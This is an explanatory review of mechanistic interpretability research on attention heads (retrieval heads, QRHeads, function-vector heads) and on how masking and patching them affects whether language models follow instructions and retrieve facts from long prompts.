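# Retrieval heads and other specialized attention heads in instruction following

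## What does an attention head do with an instruction?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so an instruction in the prompt can affect the answer only through attention.

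The attention part of a layer consists of parallel units called attention heads. Each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. A small share of heads, called retrieval heads, do most of the copying from long contexts. It is less clear whether the same heads also carry instructions. If a few heads carry a constraint (a checkable requirement in a prompt, such as a word limit or a forbidden word), measuring those heads should predict violations better than averaging attention over all heads. Most experiments on this use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 35 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

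### One head, step by step

At each token position $j$, the model keeps a running vector $x_j$ called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and every head and feed-forward layer adds its output to it. A head at position $i$ multiplies these vectors by matrices learned in training. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the vector at its own position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the vector at each position it can attend to.

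The dot product of the query with a key scores how well token $j$ matches what the head looks for at position $i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The sum stops at position $i$ because a language model cannot read later tokens. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights at one position sum to 1. For instance, three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A head's attention mass on a span of tokens, such as a constraint, is the sum of its weights over that span.

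The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights and passes the result through an output matrix:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

This output goes into the residual stream at position $i$, where later layers can use it. Vaswani and colleagues described this step as joining the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding the outputs. A researcher can therefore delete one head's term from the sum without changing the other heads in that layer.

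Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that a head does two separable jobs: the query and key matrices determine where it reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. An attention weight describes only the reading. Suppose the token with weight 0.67 has a value vector of length 0.5, and the token with weight 0.24 has one of length 4. The first contributes a vector of length about 0.3 and the second a vector of length about 1, so the token with the smaller weight contributes about three times as much. Attention sinks, tokens that draw large weights regardless of their meaning, are the best-known case of this mismatch between weight and contribution.

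The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 1,024 attention heads, in 32 layers of 32, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 70-billion version has 5,120 and the 405-billion version 16,128. Qwen3-8B, a newer model similar in size to the smallest of these, has 1,152 heads, in 36 layers of 32, by the figures in *BOSCH* (2026). In many of these models, several heads share keys and values to save memory. Four heads share each set in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and seven in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, according to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025). Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights, so researchers count them separately.

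### A constraint in the middle of a long prompt

Suppose a company gives a model a 20,000-token prompt containing product manuals and old emails, and asks for a reply to a customer. The sentence "do not mention the price" appears near token 10,000. The model writes a polite, accurate reply that includes the price.

The constraint takes up about five tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over the prompt would give them a combined attention mass of 0.00025. A head that gives them a mass of 0.3 attends to them 1,200 times as strongly. The most important moment is just before the model writes the price. The failure could have happened at several points.

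The heads may have failed to retrieve the constraint because none of them gave it much weight. Low attention at that one moment is only weak evidence of this, though, because the last tokens of the prompt may already contain information about the constraint. Heads can then retrieve it from those tokens without attending to token 10,000.

Alternatively, a head may have attended to the constraint but had little effect on whether a price comes next. The value vectors at those tokens may be short, or the output matrix may map them to something irrelevant to that prediction.

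Or the heads may have written a clear signal against the price, which later layers outweighed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment ran 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The model broke the ban more often when the word was more probable without it. The word appeared in 5% of sampled answers when its probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or more.

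Rana then took the prompts in that top group and split the forbidden word's final logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, into the amounts that each layer had added or subtracted. In the last layer, attention lowered the score by 1.2 logits when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it failed, a difference of 0.4. The feed-forward part raised it by 9.7 and 12.4 respectively, a difference of 2.7. Earlier heads may still contribute to the failures, since a feed-forward layer works on whatever they have left in the residual stream. The prompts were also very short, and attention heads are more likely to miss a constraint when the prompt also contains 10,000 tokens of email.

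### Watching heads and switching them off

The easiest evidence to collect comes from recording attention weights while a model writes and comparing failed runs with successful ones. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with attention to constraints, averaged over all heads. Asking a model to reason step by step usually lowered this attention, and it fell further on prompts where the reasoning led the model to break a constraint. This difference between group averages doesn't show that the drop caused the failures, or that it would identify a particular failing prompt. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which researchers drastically changed a model's attention patterns without changing its predictions. Recording attention is still a good way to find candidate heads, but it is weak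 evidence that they affect what the model writes.

To show that, researchers can mask a head, also called ablating it, which removes its contribution during a run. The simplest version replaces the head's output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the head's average output over a dataset, because zero is not a special value for the model.

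Patching, which replaces an activation with one saved from a run on a different prompt, is more precise. For a version of the price example in which the model obeys, a researcher can write an otherwise identical prompt that says "do not mention the colour". The researcher then saves one head's output from the colour run and inserts it into the price run. If the model now mentions the price, that head's output was necessary for obeying. The researcher can also patch from the price run into the colour run. If the model then omits the price, the head's output was sufficient.

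These two tests can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda use simple circuits to explain why. If either of two heads can do the job, removing one changes nothing, although both carry the constraint, while if the job needs both, inserting the output of only one restores nothing. Real models also contain backup heads that become active when the usual one is disabled. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so masking revealed only about 30% of the original head's contribution. A small effect from masking one head is therefore weak evidence that the head is idle. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and method can also lead to different interpretations, based on tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

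Rana used patching on the forbidden-word prompts. Where the model had obeyed, replacing the last layer's residual stream with its value from the run without the ban raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. Replacing any single layer's attention output changed it by at most 0.10. Rana did not patch individual heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few heads, spread over several layers, carry the ban together.

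Masking heads also tends to make a model worse at everything, so researchers compare the result with masking random heads. Suppose a model obeys a constraint on 80% of prompts, but only 50% after a researcher masks 20 suspected heads. If masking 20 random heads, repeated many times, gives an average of 76%, general damage explains about 4 points of the drop and the choice of heads explains the other 26. If the average were 52%, the suspected heads would matter little more than random ones. The random heads should come from the same layers as the suspected ones, because damage to an early layer disturbs the layers that build on it. Kadem and Zheng describe a study that passed this kind of test, in which suppressing 32 heads linked to toxic language cut toxic outputs by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did.

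### Predicting failures

A head can causally affect instruction following and still be useless for predicting failures, for example if it behaves the same way in nearly every run. To find out whether attention predicts failures, a researcher has to build a detector on one set of prompts and test it on held-out prompts. This is essential with 1,024 heads, because about 51 would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance even if none were related to failure. Picking the best-scoring head and reporting its score on the same prompts would overstate how well it predicts failures.

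Ignoring base rates can also mislead researchers. Rana tested an attention pattern that looked like a cause of failure, in which the forbidden word receives more attention than the words "Do not". The pattern appeared in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, which the first version of Rana's paper had not counted. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 (25%) were failures. Among the roughly 2,300 prompts with the pattern, 24% were failures, so the pattern does not help predict failure. A signature based on probabilities was a better predictor. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, and about 41% of the prompts with that signature failed.

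Rana's attention figures average over all heads, which can hide a few heads that do separate failures from successes. The usual measure for comparing the two kinds of detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

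*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained detectors on the residual stream to predict, before a model answered, whether it would succeed. The researchers chose the best settings on validation data and tested them once on held-out data. In one of the harder cases, with GPT-OSS-20B reasoning at length, a linear detector reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a more flexible one reached 0.76.

AUROC does not reflect how rare failures are, which in practice can determine whether a detector is worth using. If 50 of 1,000 prompts fail, a detector that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes raises 135 alarms, of which only 40 are real.

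### IFEval, the usual yardstick

All these methods need many prompts for which it is clear whether the model obeyed. Most studies take them from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more constraints that a short program can check. There are 25 types of constraint, including word counts, required keywords, forbidden words and a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program removes formatting marks, the first line or the last line. This avoids failing a response for opening with "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a response that exceeds the word limit.

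In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint on 77% of IFEval prompts under strict scoring. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that frontier models now score close to perfect. On their harder benchmark, *ComplexIF*, the best of 14 models passed 48% of the program-checked tasks. The smaller models used in most attention research still fail often enough for researchers to study their failures. Li and colleagues found that, under loose scoring, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct satisfied 36% of IFEval constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 64% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 75%.

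The labels can be wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) identifies several flawed test cases in IFEval and warns that a checking program can give the wrong verdict when it doesn't match its prompt. High scores may also reflect familiarity with certain constraints, since *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of them.

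IFEval also differs from the price example. Its closest constraint type forbids specific words, and a program that searches for "price" would pass a reply saying that the product costs 49 euros. Its sample prompts are only a few sentences long, so a model that fails on them has not lost the constraint among thousands of other tokens. Xu and colleagues tested conversations of four to ten user turns and found that models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The number of constraints mattered much more. With three at once, most models' pass rates fell to about a third of what they were with one.

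## What are retrieval heads, and what breaks when they are masked?

Most research on how models retrieve information from long prompts uses facts rather than constraints. The standard experiment is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. A researcher inserts a short statement, the needle, into a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Because the researcher knows which tokens contain the answer, they can see which heads attend to those tokens while the model writes.

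In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this test to find the heads that copy the needle into the answer, and named them retrieval heads. Later detectors use modified versions of their scoring method, which they first posted in 2024.

### The retrieval score

Each time the model writes a token, Wu and colleagues check two conditions. The token must belong to the needle, and the head's largest attention weight must fall on that same token inside the needle. If both hold, the head has copied the token. The retrieval score of a head $h$ is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies:

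$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that the head copied.

One of their needles recommends that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. For simplicity, this example counts only the ten words from "eat" to "day" and treats each as one token. Suppose the model writes all ten correctly, and for seven of them the head attends most to the same word in the needle. When the model writes "in", the head attends most to the first token of the prompt, an attention sink. For "on", it attends most to "sunny", which is in the needle but is the wrong word. For "day", it attends most to "day" in an unrelated sentence of the haystack. The head has copied seven of ten tokens, so its score is 0.7.

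Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests per model, using three needles, 20 context lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions at each length. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. A head can reach that level by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the tests, or a tenth of the needle in every test. To separate these cases, they also counted how often each head copied at least one token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on long texts, 12 heads copied something in every test. The other retrieval heads became active only for certain tokens or contexts.

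The score can miss retrieval because it counts only each head's largest attention weight. A head that gives 0.30 to the correct needle token and 0.31 to an attention sink scores zero at that step. The score also leaves out value vectors, so it doesn't measure how much the head adds to the residual stream.

### Few heads, shared by base and fine-tuned models

Wu and colleagues examined models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen), mostly with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and at most 0.8% scored above 0.5. A model with 1,024 heads would therefore have roughly 31 to 61 retrieval heads, of which at most about eight copy most of the needle.

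Fine-tuning changed retrieval heads little. Retrieval scores for Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, which was further trained to follow instructions, had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model apparently built from it. Instruction training therefore seems to leave the copying heads in place, though it could also train them to attend to constraints. Correlations between model families were close to zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer.

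### What goes wrong without them

Wu and colleagues found that masking the 20 heads with the highest retrieval scores in Llama-2-7B-80K reduced needle-in-a-haystack accuracy to 63.6%, while masking 20 random heads left it at 94.7%. Masking more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, reduced accuracy to below 50%.

The model still wrote fluently. With some of the strongest heads masked, it retrieved part of the needle, for example the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, it invented an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Unmasked models also failed sometimes, and when they invented an answer, their retrieval heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the prompt. Monitoring these heads might therefore detect some failures, but Wu and colleagues did not build a detector or report how often the same pattern occurs with correct answers.

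*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tested whether OLMo-2-7B could retrieve a five-character passphrase hidden in text from old books. The passphrase was random, so the model could not have memorized it. Masking 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

Masking retrieval heads impairs question answering as well as copying. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about recent news articles and measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The score was 55.7 without masking, 55.4 with 100 random heads masked and 32.3 with 100 retrieval heads masked.

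Masking retrieval heads also does damage when the prompt is short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that are each a few sentences long, the same model reasoned step by step and solved 45.1% without masking, 21.3% with 100 random heads masked and 2.0% with 100 retrieval heads masked. In one example, the problem states that a man runs three sprints three times a week, but the masked model calculated with six sessions of one sprint. This resembles an ignored constraint, because the condition was in the prompt and the model reasoned fluently without it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the model answered without written reasoning and scored between 54% and 57% whichever heads were masked. Those answers depend mainly on what the model learned in training.

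These results show that some heads matter much more than others for retrieval, but the list of heads depends on the detection method. Bayram first used a simpler detector than Wu's. It checks whether, just before the answer, a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle. This detector selected 4.1% to 8.5% of heads in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bayram then selected the same number of heads with a stricter score, based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. Of the heads that either method selected, both selected only 47% in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B.

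### Attention from the question to the relevant text

Copying poorly describes how models follow instructions. A model that obeys "reply in French" does not write those three words, so a head that attends to them would get no retrieval score for doing so.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. Their score measures how much attention the tokens of a question give to the passages that are relevant to it:

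$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{d \in D^*} A_{td}$$

Here $q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A_{td}$ is the head's attention weight from question token $t$ to passage token $d$. The inner sum is one question token's total attention to the relevant passages. If these totals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for a four-token question, the head's score is their average, 0.3. Zhang and colleagues averaged this score over 70 questions about long chat histories and called the highest-scoring heads QRHeads. The calculation requires labels for the relevant passages but not the correct answers, so a researcher could adapt it to instructions by labelling the tokens of a constraint.

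Masking the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by Wu's score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test. Only eight heads were on both lists. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues found that masking 16 QRHeads did clearly more damage than masking 16 of Wu's heads, but the gap narrowed at 32.

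Zhang and colleagues' top 64 heads and Wu's top 64 shared 32. Noise from using few examples explains only part of this difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their own method on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the top-64 lists shared 50 to 57 heads.

They also used the heads' attention to rank passages by relevance, which allows a direct comparison between selected heads and an average over all heads. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages from chat histories that each method ranked near the top.

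| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 heads by Wu's score | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 QRHeads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

A few well-chosen heads locate relevant text better than the average over all heads. In Qwen, Wu's heads were only 3.6 points better than that average, so the benefit depends heavily on the method used to detect the heads. The QRHeads' advantage came partly from the formula and partly from the more realistic questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied their formula to the needle test instead, the selected heads reached 83.4 in Llama and 79.7 in Qwen.

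### What a head writes

QRscore still measures only where a head attends. Suppose a text states that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in Paris. To answer "Yuki", the model has to connect the tower with Paris. A head may contribute by attending to "Eiffel Tower" and writing information that favours "Yuki". Wu's score would not count this contribution, because the head attends to a different word from the one the model outputs.

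Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score a head by how far its output raises the logit of the correct answer. For an answer token $y$, the contribution that a head at position $i$ takes from token $j$ is:

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\,(u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

The weight $A_{ij}$, the value vector $v_j$ and the output matrix $W_O$ are the same as in the head's output. The model uses the vector $u_y$ to convert the final residual stream into the logit of $y$. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", because its output points in an unrelated direction. Another head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3 to that logit.

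Some heads raise the answer's logit wherever they read. To avoid selecting them, Gema and colleagues subtract the contribution of an equally long stretch of ordinary context:

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j - \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the needle and $N$ is the number in the whole context. In the paper's worked example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context contributes 4.7 logits. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score at this step is about 4.5. A head's final score is the average over all correct answer tokens.

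Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share no key words. Wu's score works badly there. Its top head averaged 0.97 on the ordinary test but 0.03 on NoLiMa. To mask a head, they replaced its query with an average query, so the head attended almost evenly to the whole context. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, a 0-to-1 measure based on the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the correct one.

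In Qwen3-8B, masking the 50 heads with the highest Logit-Contribution Scores reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to zero. Masking the 50 heads ranked highest by Wu's score reduced it to 0.292, and masking random heads made little difference. Across six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, masking the top 50 heads by Logit-Contribution Score brought ROUGE-L close to zero in five models and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

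Because the method selects heads that push towards the correct answer, masking them must make that answer less likely. To check whether this alone explained the result, Gema and colleagues masked heads that push towards the answer just as strongly but draw on text outside the needle. This did no more damage than masking random heads. Masking the top heads also left the model's arithmetic and its recall of well-known facts near normal, so the failure was specific to retrieval.

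Measuring the output may not always be better than measuring attention. The researchers also tested a version of their score that replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight. Masking 50 heads chosen this way reduced ROUGE-L to 0.148 in Qwen3-8B, about halfway between the results for Wu's heads and for the full method. The two versions performed similarly in two models, and the attention-only version found the more important heads in Gemma-3-27B.

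The score also measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it can miss heads that affect the answer through later layers. When the researchers ranked Qwen3-8B's heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same. Logit-Contribution Scoring requires a known answer token. For "do not mention the price", a researcher could measure how far each head lowers the logit of "price", but a 200-word limit has no such token.

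### Damage from masking random heads

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough comparison with random heads. They selected heads by the attention mass that a question's tokens place on the tokens of its answer. This resembles QRscore, except that the model processes the question and the document separately. They then zeroed the selected heads' outputs while the model answered questions about 32,000-token texts, and did the same with many random sets of equal size from the same layers.

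| Model | Heads masked | Score without masking | Selected heads masked | Random heads masked, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 (52.6 to 85.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 (37.8 to 70.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 (52.8 to 71.2) |

Masking 64 retrieval heads in Llama lowers the score from 82.5 to 7.1, but masking a typical random set of 64 heads already lowers it by 34 points. The choice of heads explains only about 41 of the 75 points lost, so the full drop doesn't show that these heads do almost all the retrieval. With 16 heads, the total loss is only 28 points, but the choice of heads explains about 25 of them. Masking fewer heads therefore gives clearer evidence about what those heads do. Similarly, if a model starts to break constraints after a researcher masks 64 heads, much of the change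 may be general damage.

The range of damage across random sets of heads matters as much as the median. Of the 23 random sets of 16 heads in Llama, three did at least as much damage as the selected heads. A researcher who had compared against only one of those three would have concluded that the selected heads were no more important than random ones.

Ma and colleagues traced the damage to two heads in layer 8. The five random sets that contained one of these heads were the five most harmful. Masking one of the two alone lowered the score by 16.9 points, and masking the other lowered it by 10.3, although the second drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Masking any one of six other heads from the random sets lowered the score by less than one point. The model needs at least one head that the detector did not place in its top 16, so a list of retrieval heads does not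 include every head that retrieval depends on.

The harm from random masking probably also depends on the task. In Bayram's test, masking 87 random heads had no effect, but the model only had to repeat one passphrase, which it had done perfectly before masking. Ma and colleagues used harder questions, some of which required the model to combine several statements.

They also examined which tokens their selected heads attend to. In Llama, many of these heads behave like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. When a word from the question also appeared in the document, the selected heads gave 9.0% of their attention to the tokens just after it, compared with 0.4% for other heads. In Qwen2.5, the selected heads attended to the matching word itself. This kind of matching suits questions, which usually repeat words from the relevant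 passage, but it may suit constraints less well. For example, a model that has written "The standard plan costs" needs the constraint "Do not mention the price" at that point, but the two share no words except "the".

### The same heads across tasks and models

The evidence is mixed on whether different tasks use the same retrieval heads. If each task used its own, researchers studying constraints could not rely on heads found by testing fact retrieval. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared Wu-style scores across tasks and found them much more similar among question-answering tasks than between question answering and finding the right document to cite. This suggests that some retrieval heads are specific to a task.

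In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues built eight tasks from the annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each task required a model to extract one kind of fact. For three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they ranked QRHeads separately on each task, masked the top heads from one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

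Within a model, masking heads found with one of the eight tasks also reduced accuracy on the others, so these models seem to use a shared pool of heads for extracting facts. This is compatible with the differences between question answering and citation, because all eight tasks were of one type and used the same kind of document.

Anand and colleagues also patched the original outputs of the masked QRHeads back into the model. This recovered much or nearly all of the log-probability that the correct answer had lost. Patching in the outputs of random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not. The QRHeads therefore carry information about the answer, which masking alone could not establish.

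The pattern was less regular across models. When masking the heads identified from one task was especially damaging in one model, doing the same in another model often was not. After the researchers accounted for the number of heads masked, results in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. Which tasks were fragile was more consistent, with results in one model explaining 18% to 59% of the variation in another. A researcher can therefore expect some of the same tasks to fail in a new model, but has to identify the heads again.

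## Do the heads that retrieve facts also carry instructions?

Retrieval scores measure how much a head copies, but an instruction such as "reply in French" has to affect every word of the answer, so other heads may apply it. To find heads that carry a task, researchers instead test whether inserting a head's output makes the model perform that task.

### Function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave models example pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by a new word. The model had to infer from the pairs that it should output the new word's opposite.

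For each task, Todd and colleagues recorded every head's output at the last token of many such prompts and averaged it. The average keeps what the prompts have in common, which is the task, and loses most of what is specific to their words. The researchers then shuffled the answers in the example pairs, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated any task. In this neutral run they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

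$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is its average over prompts for task $t$. If the shuffled prompt ends with "fast" and inserting the head's average output raises the model's probability of "slow" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head's effect is 0.07.

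The heads with the largest effects, averaged over many tasks, are called function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues took the top ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each task, they summed these heads' average outputs into a function vector, then added it to the residual stream of other prompts. On six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a vector from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

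The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the opposite of the word in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and in 55.2% with it. The heads that produce the vector attend mostly to the answers in the example pairs, but their output is general enough to apply to a new word.

As with retrieval heads, which heads are identified depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads in GPT-J by how far their outputs departed from an average prediction. In one comparison, only two of the ten heads it selected were also in the top ten by causal effect.

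### Written instructions use mostly different heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with short written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of example pairs. For the neutral run, they replaced the instruction with unrelated text that was about equally probable under the model. They used tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks.

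Adding an instruction's function vector to a prompt with no instruction raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Some heads therefore produce a usable representation of a task from an instruction.

Most of these heads differed from those found with the example pairs. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were the same in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. The overlap in the 8B models is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from a model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

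The top instruction heads also had much smaller effects than the top demonstration heads, which suggests that a model uses more heads to read an instruction than to read demonstrations. Small effects can make a ranking unstable, which could lower the overlap. However, Davidson and colleagues found that the top instruction heads changed little between short and long instructions or between the three kinds of neutral text.

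In another experiment, mixed vectors combined the heads from one kind of prompt with the average outputs from the other. Using instruction heads with outputs from demonstrations usually reduced accuracy less than using demonstration heads with outputs from instructions. This suggests that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main demonstration heads contribute less to following instructions.

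Demonstration vectors worked in every version of OLMo-2-7B, including the base model, but instruction vectors worked less well in the base model and improved after both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Wu and colleagues found that chat training hardly changes retrieval scores, so learning to follow instructions seems mainly to change something other than the copying heads.

These tasks are much simpler than most constraints because each has a short answer and the instruction defines the whole task. A 200-word limit has to hold over a long reply while the model does something else. None of the function vector experiments described here test that.

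### Masking copying heads and task heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads. Many of the retrieval heads that Ma and colleagues found in Llama behave like induction heads, so the comparison is relevant to whether copying heads also carry tasks.

One study compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% in the other five. The induction and function-vector scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

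Some induction heads are also function-vector heads, which affects masking experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt masked the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell further than when they masked random heads. They then repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, the damage was now about the same as from masking random heads, so most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from the heads that were both types. Masking function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads.

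The same problem could arise with retrieval heads. If a model ignores constraints after a researcher masks its top retrieval heads, it may be failing to retrieve the constraints, or a few of the masked heads may also carry tasks. Masking only the retrieval heads with low function-vector scores would separate the two explanations.

The two abilities may also be connected through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads, which copy earlier text, appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads, which carry the task, appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

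### Choosing a task by masking heads

Masking can also make a model perform a specific task without any instruction. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* by choosing which heads to mask and which to keep, without changing the model's parameters. Masking heads outside the group selected for a task could improve performance on it.

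This shows that the remaining heads are enough to perform the task, but not that they normally read the instruction. The choice of mask, rather than the prompt, determines which task the model performs. When a prompt does contain an instruction, other heads may read it and activate the heads that perform the task. A head could therefore be essential for translating into French even if its activity doesn't indicate whether the model has detected a request for French.

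### Retrieving in one language and writing in another

A model that reads an English document and answers in German can't copy the answer word for word. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help with the switch between languages and called them Retrieval-Transition Heads. They adapted the retrieval score to count translations. When the model writes a German token, a head gets credit if its largest attention weight falls on the English token with the same meaning. Another language model matched the words, and about a third of its matches were wrong when compared with human judgements for English and Chinese.

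In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top 15 heads by this score included only two of the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads for English, German and Swahili. About half of the top 50 heads were the same. The strongest Retrieval-Transition Heads were mostly in the middle layers, while 18 of the top 50 retrieval heads were in the last three layers.

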